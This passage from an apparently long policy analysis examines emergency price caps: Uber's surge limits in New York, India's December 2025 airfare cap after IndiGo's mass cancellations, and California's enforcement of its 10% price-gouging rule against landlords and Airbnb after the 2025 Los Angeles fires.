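Under its national policy, Uber also promised to give the American Red Cross its commission, 20% of the whole fare, on every surge trip during disasters and relevant states of emergency. The arrangement had begun the week before the announcement, as Tropical Storm Arthur developed. The Associated Press describes the donation as Uber's own commitment, separate from its agreement with Schneiderman.

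The donation changed Uber's incentives more than the cap did. On a $20 ride at the normal fare, Uber kept $4 and the driver got $16. At 3.5x, the driver got $56, the Red Cross got $14 and Uber got nothing. Uber gave up its whole commission even at 1.1x, so during a declared emergency it earned more from an ordinary trip than from a surging one. It could still benefit from surge indirectly, by keeping drivers on the road and customers loyal.

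Uber never said that it had changed what the algorithm maximised, and donating its commissions didn't require such a change. The software could still raise fares up to the cap. The donation changed the incentives of Uber's managers, who could now lower the cap or turn surge off without losing any commission on the affected trips.

But the gift applied only once there was an emergency, so recognising one cost Uber money. This does little harm when a governor makes the decision, but it gives a company that decides for itself a reason to wait. Any such reason was probably weak for Uber, which had seen a slow response damage its reputation in Sydney. Still, a regulator copying the scheme would do well to have somebody other than the company declare the emergency.

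### Who declares the emergency

Official declarations worked well for the blizzard of January 2015. Forecasters predicted the storm, and the governors of New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts declared states of emergency before it arrived. Uber had its caps ready, and riders could read what they were in the news that afternoon.

On Friday 22 January 2016, with a storm due that weekend, Uber said it planned to cap its prices, but only if officials declared a state of emergency or a state attorney general advised it to. Chew listed Washington, Virginia, Maryland and the Philadelphia area as having already declared emergencies, but not New York, so New Yorkers reading the news that morning knew what the cap would be but not whether it would apply.

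Schneiderman announced on Twitter that Uber would cap its fares in New York City. Digital Trends reported that the snow emergency covered only the city and that the cap would last until Mayor Bill de Blasio declared it over. This arrangement was flexible enough to handle a storm that fell short of a statewide emergency, and it made the size of the cap and its end point public. It also depended on an attorney general who was paying attention and had an agreement with the company. Lyft, which had no part in that agreement, turned surge off wherever officials had declared an emergency.

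Neither kind of official trigger helps much in the first hour of an attack. A governor needs time to establish what has happened, and by then many people nearby have already ordered a car. In Sydney, London and Chelsea, riders depended on someone at Uber to notice what was happening and limit prices.

Uber has since begun watching for emergencies around the clock from four regional security centres, according to its undated *Looking Out for the Uber Community During an Emergency*. If staff decide that a major emergency "may have occurred", they look into it and "may immediately cap" fares nearby. This wording helps riders by letting staff act on a suspicion before they have the facts, but it leaves the decision entirely to the company. The policy doesn't specify how high capped fares can be, how quickly staff must act or when a cap must end.

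During an attack, acting quickly is probably worth the loss of outside control. If a centre caps prices over what turns out to be a burst water main, some drivers earn less for half an hour and some riders wait longer. If it fails to cap prices during a shooting, people trying to get away face fares they may be unable to pay. Because the second mistake is much worse, staff ought to act even when they have little evidence, which a governor can't easily do.

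The argument for company discretion is much weaker for storms and strikes. Officials have hours or days to make a public decision, and a declaration specifies a time and place that anyone can use to check the company's prices. A private decision leaves no such record, so if Uber doesn't cap fares during a flood, outsiders can't tell whether its staff missed the flood, judged it too minor or preferred the revenue.

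Uber also promises to review unintended charges during an emergency and work to refund them. Refunds reduce the harm from a cap that starts late, but only for people who took the ride. The 227 people who gave up in the invented emergency paid nothing, so a refund couldn't compensate them for a cap that started an hour late.

Uber could also let its security centres decide when an emergency has begun, but commit in advance to a published price ceiling and publish the time of each decision. The centres could act just as quickly, and outsiders could at least see how long they took.

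### What binds Uber now

The agreement's three-year term ended in July 2017. New York's price-gouging law still applies to Uber, and the company says it follows local emergency laws. But its current descriptions of emergency pricing don't include the 60-day formula or the promise to give away its commission. Uber says only that its team caps surge in an area "when circumstances warrant it".

On 29 September 2023, after the agreement had ended, flooding from heavy rain shut down parts of New York's transit system. Buckley and Carrion (2023) reported that a colleague's Uber commute, usually about $45, was priced at $132.90, or about 2.95 times the usual fare. New York's cap of January 2015 would have limited the fare to $126, but the uberX cap of January 2016 would have allowed up to $157.50. The end of the agreement may therefore have made no difference to this fare, but the greater loss was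 that Uber was no longer held to a published limit.

By then a later attorney general, Letitia James, was writing more exact rules under a power the legislature had given her office in 2020. One of her March 2023 proposals was written for dynamic pricing. It would have let her office set the baseline at the median price of the same service at the same time one week before the emergency. A separate proposal treated an increase of more than 10% as possible gouging.

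Together these would have been far stricter than the 2014 formula, which set its ceiling near the top of two months of prices rather than starting from the median of a single day's. In Houston, more than three-quarters of the people who opened the app saw no surge, so during most hours the median would have been the normal fare and the threshold would have been about 1.1x. If the median fare for that New York commute was $45, any fare above $49.50 would have been suspect.

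A median is also harder to manipulate than a near-maximum, since a few extreme fares barely move it. But it relies on a single week, so the baseline would be wrong if the previous Friday was a holiday or had a storm.

James completed six rules on 28 January 2026. *Understanding New York’s New Price-Gouging Rules* (Ryan, 2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that an increase of more than 10% during a disruption now creates a presumption of a gross disparity. For a seller with more than 30% of the market, any increase creates a presumption that it broke the law. Uber could well exceed that share in New York City, depending on whether the market includes taxis and trains. Ryan doesn't mention the median baseline for dynamic pricing, so it is unclear whether that part of the 2023 proposal survived.

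A company can rebut these presumptions, so they are not caps. One way is to show that its profit on each sale stayed the same, which may matter a great deal for ride-hailing. Suppose Uber keeps $9 of a $45 fare and the driver gets $36. If drivers won't come out in a flood for less than $72, Uber could charge $81, still keep $9, and argue that its profit hadn't changed. If it kept 20% of the $81 instead, it would make $16.20 and lose that defence. The rule therefore gives a platform a reason to take a fixed dollar commission in emergencies, much like the commission cap that Hall describes, and lets the rest of a higher fare go to drivers.

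Uber could also argue that drivers' higher pay is itself a cost. Ryan lists labour among the legitimate costs, but the law requires the extra cost to be outside the seller's control, and Uber's software sets the pay offered to drivers. The 2014 formula avoided disputes over whether a flood imposed such a cost or Uber chose it.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that wants states to repeal price-gouging laws, argues in *New York’s Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* that they risk punishing businesses for the extraordinary efforts that emergencies require. This objection has some force for drivers, who do have to be persuaded onto flooded roads. It has less force for the platform's share of the fare, and the defence based on profit per sale already distinguishes between the two.

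The law still leaves unclear what triggers it and whether it covers rides. Alongside the final rules, James proposed another that would give specific examples of weather that counts as an abnormal disruption. If she adopts it, companies will have less reason to wait for a declaration before a storm. BillTrack50 (2025) lists a bill that would name ride-hailing, taxis and other hired transport in the statute, and it was in committee in January 2026. The present law may already cover rides, since Schneiderman applied it to Uber 12 years ago, but the bill would remove an argument that a company could raise in court.

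A strike on the Long Island Rail Road, which carries more than 250,000 people each weekday, soon showed how the new arrangement works in practice. Workers walked out just after midnight on Saturday 16 May 2026. Newsday reported that Uber quoted a traveller arriving at Kennedy Airport that morning $297 for the trip home to St. James, and that Lyft quoted a man $350 from Manhattan to North Babylon. Uber said it was "limiting surge" on Long Island and that the extra money was going to drivers. Lyft said its surge prices were within the normal range. On Monday afternoon, James warned ride-hailing and car-rental companies against price gouging and asked people to report illegal increases to her office (D'Iorio, 2026, *NY AG warns against price gouging as LIRR strike drags on*).

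If Uber's account is right, it acted two days before the attorney general spoke. But it didn't say what the limit was, and Newsday doesn't give the usual price of either trip. The traveller at Kennedy refused the fare and waited for her husband. She had no published limit to compare her quote with, as she would have had ten years earlier, in January 2016, when the ceiling was 3.5x. She could file a complaint, but the attorney general's office would have to work out what the ride should have cost.

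## What happened when India capped airfares in December 2025?

In December 2025, India's Ministry of Civil Aviation published a table of maximum fares for the whole country, which gave passengers a limit to check fares against. IndiGo, which carries about two-thirds of the country's domestic passengers, had cancelled thousands of flights, and other airlines' fares had risen several-fold. The airlines had almost no notice of the caps, and they were already selling seats priced by their revenue management systems on their own and other companies' websites.

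### A shortage of seats

The disruption began when IndiGo failed to adjust its rosters in time for new safety rules from the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), India's airline regulator. The rules lengthened pilots' rest periods and tightened limits on night flying. *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test*, a Wolters Kluwer essay on competition law, puts the total at about 4,500 cancelled flights between 1 and 9 December, affecting more than a million passengers. The worst day was Friday 5 December, when IndiGo cancelled more than 1,000 flights, according to Fatimah (2025) in *India orders airlines to cap fares amid IndiGo traffic chaos*. The airline normally operated about 2,300 flights a day.

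Passengers who still had to travel turned to Air India, SpiceJet and Akasa Air. Air India reportedly charged close to 60,000 rupees for Delhi to Mumbai, and fares on some routes passed 90,000. *Inflation, capacity and crisis* (Asoodani, 2025) gives a lower figure for Delhi to Mumbai, just over 28,000 rupees on Saturday 6 December, still well above the usual fare. The Wire's *Indigo Chaos* (2025) describes a family of four at Delhi airport whose return tickets had cost a total of 27,000 rupees. After IndiGo cancelled their flight home, new tickets would have cost 200,000. People noticed and reported these fares, so they show how high prices went but not what a typical passenger paid.

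Other airlines could compete for IndiGo's stranded passengers only if they had empty seats. On 5 December IndiGo cancelled at least 43% of its usual flights. If it normally carried two-thirds of all passengers, the other airlines would have had to carry almost 90% more people than usual to take everyone it left behind. SpiceJet did add 100 flights, but airlines could not have found hundreds of spare aircraft and crews in a week, whatever fares they charged. Wolters Kluwer argues that the market failed a test because rivals raised fares when they should have competed harder against the faltering market leader. However, the shortage of seats gave each airline its own reason to charge more without agreeing on it with the others, and their software would have raised fares without anyone's instruction.

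The government also tried to restore flights by relaxing some of the pilot-rest rules for IndiGo until 10 February. Pilots' unions said this compromised safety.

### The ministry's table of fares

On 4 December, during the crisis, a member of parliament asked whether the government was considering a cap or "algorithmic regulation" of airfares. The Ministry of Civil Aviation replied in *Hike in Air Fare During Festival Seasons* (2025) that airfares "are not subject to regulation by the Government". It added that it did step in under exceptional circumstances, such as the pandemic, the Maha Kumbh pilgrimage and the Pahalgam attack in Kashmir.

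Two days later it intervened again. New Indian's *MoCA Enforces Emergency Fare Caps Amid IndiGo Disruptions* (2025) lists the fare limits in the 6 December order, and the example routes below come from The Wire.

| Length of flight | Example | Maximum fare (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 km | Delhi–Jaipur | 7,500 |
| 500–1,000 km | Delhi–Bhopal | 12,000 |
| 1,000–1,500 km | Delhi–Mumbai | 15,000 |
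| Over 1,500 km | Delhi–Chennai | 18,000 |

The limits ran from roughly US$80 to US$200. They excluded taxes and two airport charges, the user development fee and the passenger service fee. They didn't apply to business class or to flights under UDAN, a government scheme that subsidises regional routes. The Hitavada's *Govt introduces airfare caps amid IndiGo flight disruptions* (2025) pointed out that the order was unclear about whether the limits covered premium economy.

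The ministry tried to close some obvious loopholes in the cap. The same limits applied to airline websites, apps, counters and travel agents. Airlines had to keep tickets on sale at every fare level, and Punekar News' *Govt Caps Airfares After Mass Flight Cancellations* (2025) reports that they could not cut capacity or manipulate seat inventory to get past the limits. Anyone can check a price on a website, but checking whether an airline has held back its cheaper seats requires the airline's own data.

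The ministry did not disclose a formula for the limits, though analysts told Asoodani that the limits broadly matched airlines' costs. Unlike Uber's cap in New York, the Indian cap depended only on distance, so any passenger could in principle work out the maximum fare for a flight. But The Hitavada wrongly reported the limit for Delhi to Mumbai as 18,000 rupees, when the flight's distance put it in the 15,000-rupee band.

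The order came too late to help people who had already paid. Fares had been rising since 3 December, and analysts said that passengers who rebooked in the days before the order had often paid double the new maximum.

### Air India overrides its software

Air India says it acted before the ministry did. In a statement on 6 December, reproduced in Mathrubhumi's *Air India caps economy class fares on all non-stop domestic flights* (2025), the company said that it and its sister airline Air India Express had capped economy fares on non-stop domestic flights since 4 December to "prevent the usual demand-and-supply mechanism being applied by revenue management systems". If so, the company overrode its pricing software on the same day that the ministry told parliament that fares were up to the airlines.

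Air India did not disclose how high its own cap was. That cap was probably above the ministry's limits on at least some routes, because the airline later offered refunds to economy passengers who had paid more than those limits while it was switching to them.

The statement was a response to screenshots of very expensive itineraries on other companies' booking sites. Air India said these trips had one or two stops, or combined economy with premium economy or business class, and that it was "not technically possible to cap all such permutations".

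The number of combinations of routes and cabins grows quickly. A hypothetical airline that flies between every pair of 30 airports has 30 × 29 = 870 non-stop routes, counting each direction separately. With one stop, there are 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360 itineraries, or 219,240 combinations if each leg can be in any of three cabins. Trips with two stops add nearly 18 million more.

But Air India wouldn't need a separate limit for each combination. If it capped every economy leg, a trip with two long flights would cost at most 36,000 rupees before taxes, as long as the booking site just added the two fares. It could also check the total price once, at the time of sale. Air India could presumably do this only on its own website, so its claim is more convincing for other companies' sites.

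Even the simple limits took time to load. On the morning of Monday 8 December, Firstpost's *Air India rolls out fare caps* (2025) reported that Air India Express had finished applying the caps and that Air India needed a few more hours. The company blamed its dependence on external systems. Uber, which had only its own app to change, said it could turn surge pricing off within minutes.

A cap also changes how many seats the software saves for late buyers. In Belobaba's airline example, the software held back eight seats for $1,000 passengers instead of selling them at $700. If a government limited the top fare to $800, the sixth seat held back would have a 91% chance of selling at that price, so it would be worth about $727, more than the $700 the airline could get now. The seventh would have an 84% chance and be worth about $673. The software would therefore hold back only six seats, and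 people who have to book at the last minute would be less likely to find one. This hardly matters at the height of a crisis, when nearly every seat will sell at the maximum fare, but it matters more if the cap stays in place for months.

### Did the airlines comply?

Many passengers thought airlines were not following the caps. On 7 December, several told reporters that flights from Delhi to Bengaluru and Mumbai were selling for 65,000 to 75,000 rupees, against limits of 18,000 and 15,000. Neither taxes nor a single stop in economy class can explain a gap that large. A business-class leg could, and so could the delay in loading the new fares, since the order was only a day old. The Wire doesn't specify the cabin or the number of stops, so some of these fares may have been lawful.

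The largest body of evidence is a survey by LocalCircles, an Indian community platform, with 25,519 responses from 291 districts. Dhanam Online's *Who cares for fare caps?* reported the results about a week after the order. Of the passengers who had searched for domestic flights since 6 December, 59% said they had seen some or many breaches of the cap, 21% said every fare they checked had complied, and the rest were unsure.

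The sample is large, but people chose whether to respond, and those who were angry about a fare had more reason to do so. Respondents also had to judge what counted as a breach. A booking site may show the price with taxes and airport charges included, so a total of 8,500 rupees for a 400 km flight could well have been within the 7,500 limit. It was also unclear whether the cap covered connecting flights. Dhanam Online describes it as covering only non-stop routes, but that restriction does not appear in New Indian's detailed account of the order. And a passenger who saw one excessive fare among 20 falls into the same 59% as one who saw only excessive fares. The survey shows that most respondents believed they had seen a breach, but it doesn't measure what share of fares or tickets broke the limits.

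Air India's promise to refund economy passengers whatever they had paid above the cap is firmer evidence that some people overpaid, because the company would otherwise have had little reason to make it. Firstpost does not report how many people qualified. The 6.1 billion rupees that IndiGo refunded that week was for cancelled and disrupted flights, not fares above the cap.

The government was best placed to settle the question. It had promised to follow fares through "real-time data" and to correct any breach immediately, according to IANS's *IndiGo crisis*. Its routine checks were much weaker. Once a month, a DGCA unit checks airline websites to see whether fares on 78 routes, which carry about 27% of domestic traffic, fall within the range the airline itself has declared. A four-day surge can easily fall between two monthly checks, and a fare of 60,000 rupees would pass if it was within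 the airline's declared range.

On 18 December another member of parliament asked what monitoring and penalties were in place. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's reply, *Air Fare Regulation for Festive Seasons* (2025), again described the monthly checks on 78 routes, but mentioned no penalties and gave no figures on compliance with the cap. Airlines probably exceeded the limits in the first few days, but outsiders can't tell how often without the airlines' sales records.

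### When the cap ended

The cap lasted 107 days, from 6 December 2025 until 23 March 2026. Republic World's *India Removes Cap On Domestic Airfares From March 23* (2026) quotes the ministry's order as saying that the cap "shall stand withdrawn with effect from 23rd March, 2026", and Babushahi's *Will flight tickets get expensive now?* (2026) quotes the order's opening, which identifies the cap as the one introduced on 6 December. Kerala Kaumudi's *Airfare cap removed* (2025), published on 21 December, says that the cap ran only until 15 December and that the ministry had since withdrawn it, but the same newspaper later reported the March withdrawal in *No more ceilings* (2026). The mistaken date may have come from IndiGo's forecast that its flights would return to normal between 10 and 15 December.

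The fares in the December article also suggest that the cap was still in force. The article lists Christmas fares to Kerala next to the normal fares. The last column below adds the ministry's maximum, based on the straight-line distance between the airports.

| Route | Normal fare (rupees) | Christmas fare | Maximum before taxes and charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru–Kochi | 4,000–4,500 | 8,750–9,000 | 7,500 |
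| Bengaluru–Thiruvananthapuram | 4,000–4,500 | 12,750–13,900 | 12,000 |
| Bengaluru–Kannur | 3,700–4,500 | 8,600–9,400 | 7,500 |
| Chennai–Kochi | 4,000–5,300 | 11,500–13,400 | 12,000 |
| Chennai–Thiruvananthapuram | 5,500–6,000 | 13,750–17,000 | 12,000 |
| Mumbai–Kochi | 5,300–6,000 | 14,500–16,000 | 15,000 |
| Mumbai–Thiruvananthapuram | 7,000–7,500 | 15,000–16,500 | 15,000 |
| Delhi–Kochi | 8,500–9,500 | 15,800–19,000 | 18,000 |
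| Delhi–Thiruvananthapuram | 8,000–8,500 | 16,750–19,000 | 18,000 |

On eight of the nine routes, the highest Christmas fare was 1,000 to 1,900 rupees above the cap, which is about what taxes and airport charges would add. Flights from Bengaluru to Kochi and to Thiruvananthapuram normally cost the same, but Thiruvananthapuram is slightly more than 500 km away, so its cap was 4,500 rupees higher. Its Christmas fares were also 4,000 to 4,900 rupees higher, which suggests that the cap was still in force then and had not ended a week earlier.

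Kerala Kaumudi doesn't explain how it collected the fares, and the 17,000-rupee fare from Chennai to Thiruvananthapuram doesn't fit the pattern. Still, the fares are some evidence that by Christmas the airlines were mostly keeping to the cap and charging as much as it allowed. Most of the listed fares were probably lawful, although the newspaper accused the airlines of robbing passengers. On these routes the cap was between about 1.7 and 3 times the normal fare, so it restrained airlines only when demand was very high.

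The order of 6 December set no end date and said the cap would last until fares stabilised or the ministry reviewed it. Stable fares are a hard condition to apply, because capped fares can look stable even during a shortage. The number of flights is a better guide. IndiGo expected to recover by mid-December. Its exemption from the pilot-rest rules ended on 10 February, and the cap continued for almost six weeks after that.

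### Removal, and a threat to bring the cap back

The Federation of Indian Airlines, whose members include IndiGo, Air India and SpiceJet, petitioned the ministry to remove the cap immediately. It argued that the December crisis was over and that the industry was under financial stress. War in the Middle East had raised fuel prices and disrupted international routes. Nayar (2026), in the aviation blog post *Did India Just Free Airlines From a Fare Trap*, describes the cap as a "financial stranglehold" that airlines had fought for months. A limit that applies mainly at the busiest times could cost airlines a lot, since they make much of their money then, but Republic World's account of the petition gives no figure for the lost revenue.

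The ministry said in its order that it was withdrawing the cap because of the recovery from the crisis. Kerala Kaumudi attributed the decision to the airlines' extra costs from the war. Both may have contributed, but the costs explain the timing better, because IndiGo's flights had recovered well before March.

The ministry also warned that fares had to remain "reasonable, transparent and commensurate with market conditions" and that it would take a serious view of any excessive surge, according to Outlook Business' *Cong, AAP Slam Govt's Move to Remove Caps on Domestic Airfares* (2026). Oneindia (2026) reports that controls could return on particular routes and that the DGCA was to track fares in real time. The opposition Congress party called the withdrawal of the caps a "free pass to loot" travellers.

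The ministry did not define an excessive fare. An airline might keep its prices down for a while because it can't tell which fares the ministry would consider excessive, but only if it expects the ministry to act. Passengers no longer had a number to compare their fares with.

Newspapers predicted that fares would rise steeply after the withdrawal, but its effect is hard to establish because fuel became more expensive at the same time. Even a careful comparison of fares before and after 23 March would not easily separate the two causes. In November 2026 a lawyer told India's Supreme Court that domestic fares had risen by as much as 700% for the Diwali festival, or to eight times their earlier level. The figure was part of a legal argument and presumably described the most extreme fare the lawyer could find. The judges declined to hear the complaint urgently, and one replied, "Don't travel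 by air. Next case", as Prokerala's *'Don't travel by air'* (2026) reports.

### The competition case and the Supreme Court

The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026) reports that IndiGo paid regulatory fines over the disruption and that its chief executive, Pieter Elbers, left. The airline's share of the domestic market still reached a record 66.3% by June 2026.

The Competition Commission of India decided in February 2026 that IndiGo's cancellations warranted an investigation for abuse of a dominant position. The case does not address the other airlines' fares. Wolters Kluwer explains that none of those airlines was likely to count as dominant on its own, and that raising prices at the same time as a competitor is illegal only if the companies agreed to do it. Competition law therefore offered little help against the surge in fares, leaving the ministry's cap as the main remedy.

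IndiGo has offered commitments to resolve the case. According to Prokerala's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026), the airline would convene a crisis group online within 15 minutes of a large-scale disruption, not overcharge passengers, and temporarily hand over take-off and landing slots to airport authorities. A disruption counts as large-scale if it affects more than 30% of a day's planned capacity, or about 690 flights on a schedule of 2,300. IndiGo's cancellations on Friday 5 and Saturday 6 December would have passed this threshold. It's less clear that Sunday's would have, although passengers were still reporting very high fares that day. The promise not to overcharge would bind only IndiGo, and much of the anger in December was about competitors' fares. The commission had finished its public consultation by 19 August but had not made a final decision, according to Prokerala's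 *CCI notifies new rules for commitment applications in antitrust cases* (2026).

Before the crisis, the activist S. Laxminarayanan had asked the Supreme Court to order an independent regulator and guidelines on airfares, and on 17 November 2025 the court asked the government to respond. The Pioneer's *Supreme Court to hear airfare regulation plea on July 13* (2026) reports that in his petition he objects to "unjustified dynamic pricing algorithms" and claims that no authority has the power to cap fares. The ministry capped them less than three weeks after the court took up the case. In January 2026, while the cap was still in force, the judges called the steep rise in fares "exploitation" and singled out increases during festivals.

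The court then pressed the government for new rules. The government submitted a draft in a sealed envelope in August and told the judges on 16 October that the rules were final (Shrivastava, 2026, *Rules On Airfare Pricing Finalised, To Be Published Within Two Weeks*). It published them on 31 October, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The judges had asked to see the published rules by their next hearing, on 16 November.

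The Pioneer's *Centre gets power to step in on airfares under new aviation rules* (2026) describes the relevant provision, Rule 192. Airlines will still set their own fares, as they have since 1994, and file them with the DGCA. But the government can issue written directions on fares if it decides that the situation is extraordinary and that the public interest requires it to act. A direction must be proportionate and state how long it will last. This would prevent another open-ended cap like the one of 6 December, although the government could still choose a long period.

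The new Rule 192 is vaguer than the 1937 rules about when the government may act. The old rules let the DGCA intervene against predatory or excessive pricing and oligopolistic behaviour, but Rule 192 doesn't list these grounds. Pavithran (2026) notes in *India introduces new airfare rules* that the new rules don't define an extraordinary situation either. They also set no maximum fare, whereas India's limits on ride-hailing fares are written in advance. If another large airline cancels half its flights, the ministry will again have to decide when to cap fares and at what level while passengers are already paying the higher fares.

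## Can a cap be enforced when thousands of sellers set the prices?

Uber can cap every ride in a city with one change to its software, and India's ministry had only a handful of airlines to deal with. On marketplaces such as Airbnb and Amazon, thousands of sellers set their own prices, some with pricing tools and some by hand. Some sellers may not know that a cap applies to them, and officials usually have to find offenders one listing at a time.

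### California's 10% rule

On 7 January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires broke out in and around Los Angeles. They displaced just under 13,000 households, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1365 (Allen)* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom declared a state of emergency the same day, which triggered section 396 of California's Penal Code.

California's Section 396 is a standing limit on price increases that applies once the president, the governor or a local authority declares an emergency. Sellers of listed necessities, including food, fuel, hotel rooms and rental homes, may then not raise their prices by more than 10%. For most of these the limit lasts 30 days, and officials can extend it. A violation is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in county jail and a fine of up to $10,000. Prosecutors can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, the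 Santa Monica Daily Press reported. California's law sets a fixed percentage, whereas New York's left a court to decide what price was "unconscionably excessive".

The baseline for a rental home is normally its earlier rent. A landlord whose last tenant paid $3,000 a month can ask the next one for $3,300. If the owner hasn't rented or advertised the home in the past year, the law instead uses 160% of the fair market rent, a local figure that the federal housing department publishes. If the fair market rent for a certain size of flat is $2,500, an owner can ask at most $4,000, or $4,200 if the flat is furnished. GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026) reproduces the full section of the law with its latest amendments.

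This substitute caps the rent but doesn't show whether anyone raised it. A luxury flat of that size that would have rented for $6,000 before the fires breaks the rule at the same price, while a shabby one worth $2,000 can legally come onto the market at nearly double that. In autumn 2025 Los Angeles County raised the figure from 160% to 200%, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re* (2025), which would make the ceiling for the unfurnished flat $5,000.

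### Counting suspicious listings

Within days of the fires, Chelsea Kirk, who works for a tenants' rights group, started an online spreadsheet of steep rent increases. More than 150 volunteers eventually contributed to the project, called The Rent Brigade. LAist's *How widespread is post-fire rent gouging?* reports their first results. Between 7 and 18 January they found 1,343 listings on Zillow, a property website, that appeared to break the law.

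Only 442 of these were existing listings whose owners had raised the rent by more than 10%. The other 901 were new to the market and above the 160% ceiling, so two-thirds of the count doesn't directly show a price increase. Together, the listings exceeded the legal limits by $7.7 million a month, an average of about $5,700 each, which suggests that many of the homes were expensive. But the volunteers found the steepest increases among cheaper homes. The median increase was 46% in the cheapest quarter of listings and 27% in the most expensive quarter.

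The volunteers also found that suspicious listings kept increasing after prosecutors promised a crackdown, peaking on 16 January. Kirk thought landlords were learning they could get away with it. However, the group had relied on public submissions until about 15 January, when it finished a tool that collected Zillow listings automatically, so better counting may explain some of the increase.

A year after the fires, the group had counted more than 18,000 listings, and The Real Deal's *If hundreds of LA landlords gouged rents post-wildfires, where are the lawsuits?* (2026) reported the group's estimate of nearly $50 million in excess rent. The property industry complained that the group relied too heavily on Zillow, according to the Commercial Observer. That criticism of the totals is fair, since people enter details wrongly and tenants didn't necessarily pay the advertised rents. Still, 442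 increases above the limit on one website in 12 days are good evidence that breaches were common.

### Many warnings, few cases

Officials received far fewer complaints than the number of listings the volunteers counted, and they took very few of those complaints to court. The table combines figures from the city attorney's report, the California Attorney General, Santa Monica Daily Press' *Board Extends Price Gouging Protections Amid Wildfire Investigations* and LAist's *After the fires, LA passed new laws against rent gouging*.

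| Office | Complaints and warnings | Cases and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles City Attorney, to December 2025 | More than 1,100 referrals investigated, about 500 cease-and-desist letters to owners and agents | Three civil lawsuits, four criminal cases (two of them about boarding animals) |
| State Attorney General, 2025 | More than 700 warning letters to hotels and landlords | Charges against four estate agents and a landlord |
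| Los Angeles County's consumer department, early 2026 | Nearly 1,900 open investigations | No fines |
| County District Attorney, early 2026 | Not reported | No charges |

The city attorney's office considered its letters highly effective because most of the owners and agents who received them settled without a lawsuit. The office demanded that they cut the rent and refund the excess with 10% interest. By October 2025, after nine months, it had recovered about $100,000 this way. The following June, the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re* (2026) described a further refund of $131,079 to the tenant of one house.

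Refunds help tenants but do little to deter landlords. Suppose a landlord overcharges by an amount E over a year. If nobody notices, the landlord keeps E. If the city notices, the landlord returns E and pays another 0.1E in interest. With a probability q of being caught, the expected gain is

(1 − q)E − 0.1qE = (1 − 1.1q)E,

which is positive unless q is above about 91%. Fines and criminal charges would change the calculation, but The Rent Brigade counted only 13 people charged over rents, against more than 18,000 suspicious listings. Legal fees and bad publicity presumably put off some landlords as well.

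The criminal cases show how slow this kind of enforcement is. A couple who had lost their home in the Eaton fire applied to rent a house through an estate agent, Mike Kobeissi, then learned that the price had risen 38%. They turned it down and complained to the state. Kobeissi was sentenced for false advertising in July 2026, 18 months after the fire. His sentence included probation, 100 hours of community service and a $20,000 payment to a relief fund, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Sentence Against Southern California Real Estate Agent* (2026).

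The cap was easier to enforce against large landlords, and one lawsuit against a company with many homes can help more tenants than hundreds of letters. Blueground, which rents out furnished homes, agreed to repay every customer it had overcharged, pay $1.2 million in penalties and follow a five-year injunction against price gouging.

Some tenants also had little reason to complain, because insurers often pay the rent of people whose houses have burned down. A tenant who isn't paying the rent may never check whether it is legal. The law explicitly rejects the defence that an insurer was paying, and in January 2026 the city sued the firm 911 Housing Solutions over housing it had provided to insurance customers.

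To add enforcers, the city of Los Angeles gave tenants a right to sue, and the county gave its consumer department the power to fine landlords directly. LAist reported a year after the fires that nobody had used either. Legal aid groups had more success under the state law. LAFLA's *One Year After the Wildfires* reports that they settled with every defendant in one lawsuit.

The city attorney also found gaps in section 396 itself. It covered only leases of up to a year, so a landlord could avoid it by offering a longer one. Owners could also switch from monthly to daily rates or justify an increase with the cost of repairs. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed a bill closing or narrowing these gaps, which should take effect in January 2027. An owner who newly switches to daily rates will be able to charge at most one-thirtieth of the 160% figure per night, or about $133 for the flat in the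 example above.

### What Airbnb, Zillow and Redfin changed

The property websites could act on many more listings than prosecutors could. Airbnb's optional Smart Pricing tool automatically adjusts a host's price as demand changes. The company disabled it for Los Angeles and Ventura counties after the fires, according to Claims Journal's *Los Angeles Sues Airbnb for Alleged Price Gouging Following Wildfires* (2025). It also blocked hosts in the affected areas from raising prices by more than 10% and showed them a warning about the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, praised these measures.

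Zillow used its internal systems to flag increases above the limit and removed hundreds of listings. Redfin, a brokerage with its own listing site, was more hesitant. It told customers to report suspicious listings to the database that supplies them, and used its own data to identify possible violations and alert the landlords. Its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, said the company was "constrained" in refusing a listing whose price looked too high (Botros, 2025, *Top real estate CEO says fire-ravaged LA residents are desperate*).

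The companies had different information and different control over the sale. Airbnb handles both the booking and the payment, so blocking a price in its system limits what the guest pays. Zillow can remove an advertisement, but the landlord and the tenant may agree on another rent by telephone. A website checking only advertised rents would have missed what happened to one of Redfin's own agents, who had lost her home. She called about a house advertised at $5,600 a month, and the landlord asked for $11,000.

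Zillow may also lack some of the data needed to set the baseline. It can compare a listing's current price with its earlier ones, but it may not know whether the owner rented the house privately six months before the fires. Airbnb has the same problem with homes that are new to its site.

### What did pricing software do?

Less is known about software's role in setting rents in Los Angeles than about its role in Uber's surges. The volunteers recorded the rents listed on Zillow, but not how owners chose them. In the two negotiations described above where the price was raised, a person seems to have made the decision, though a landlord could have consulted a pricing tool first.

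The most specific allegation about software comes from the city's lawsuit against Airbnb, which alleged that between 7 and 17 January prices rose by more than 10% on at least 2,000 properties in Los Angeles, and possibly more than 3,000, before Airbnb disabled Smart Pricing. The city later raised the minimum to 2,600, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto’s Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (2026). Neither that announcement nor the news reports of the case establish how many of those hosts had turned on Smart Pricing. Hosts who had not must have raised their prices by hand or with another company's software.

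The tool could also have broken the 10% rule without responding to the fires. The city's period began on a Tuesday and ended on the Friday before a holiday weekend, when nightly prices often rise anyway. Section 396 gives hotels a defence for regularly scheduled seasonal increases, but its rules on rental housing include no such defence. The reports don't specify which nights the city compared, so it's unclear how many of the 2,600 increases were ordinary weekend pricing.

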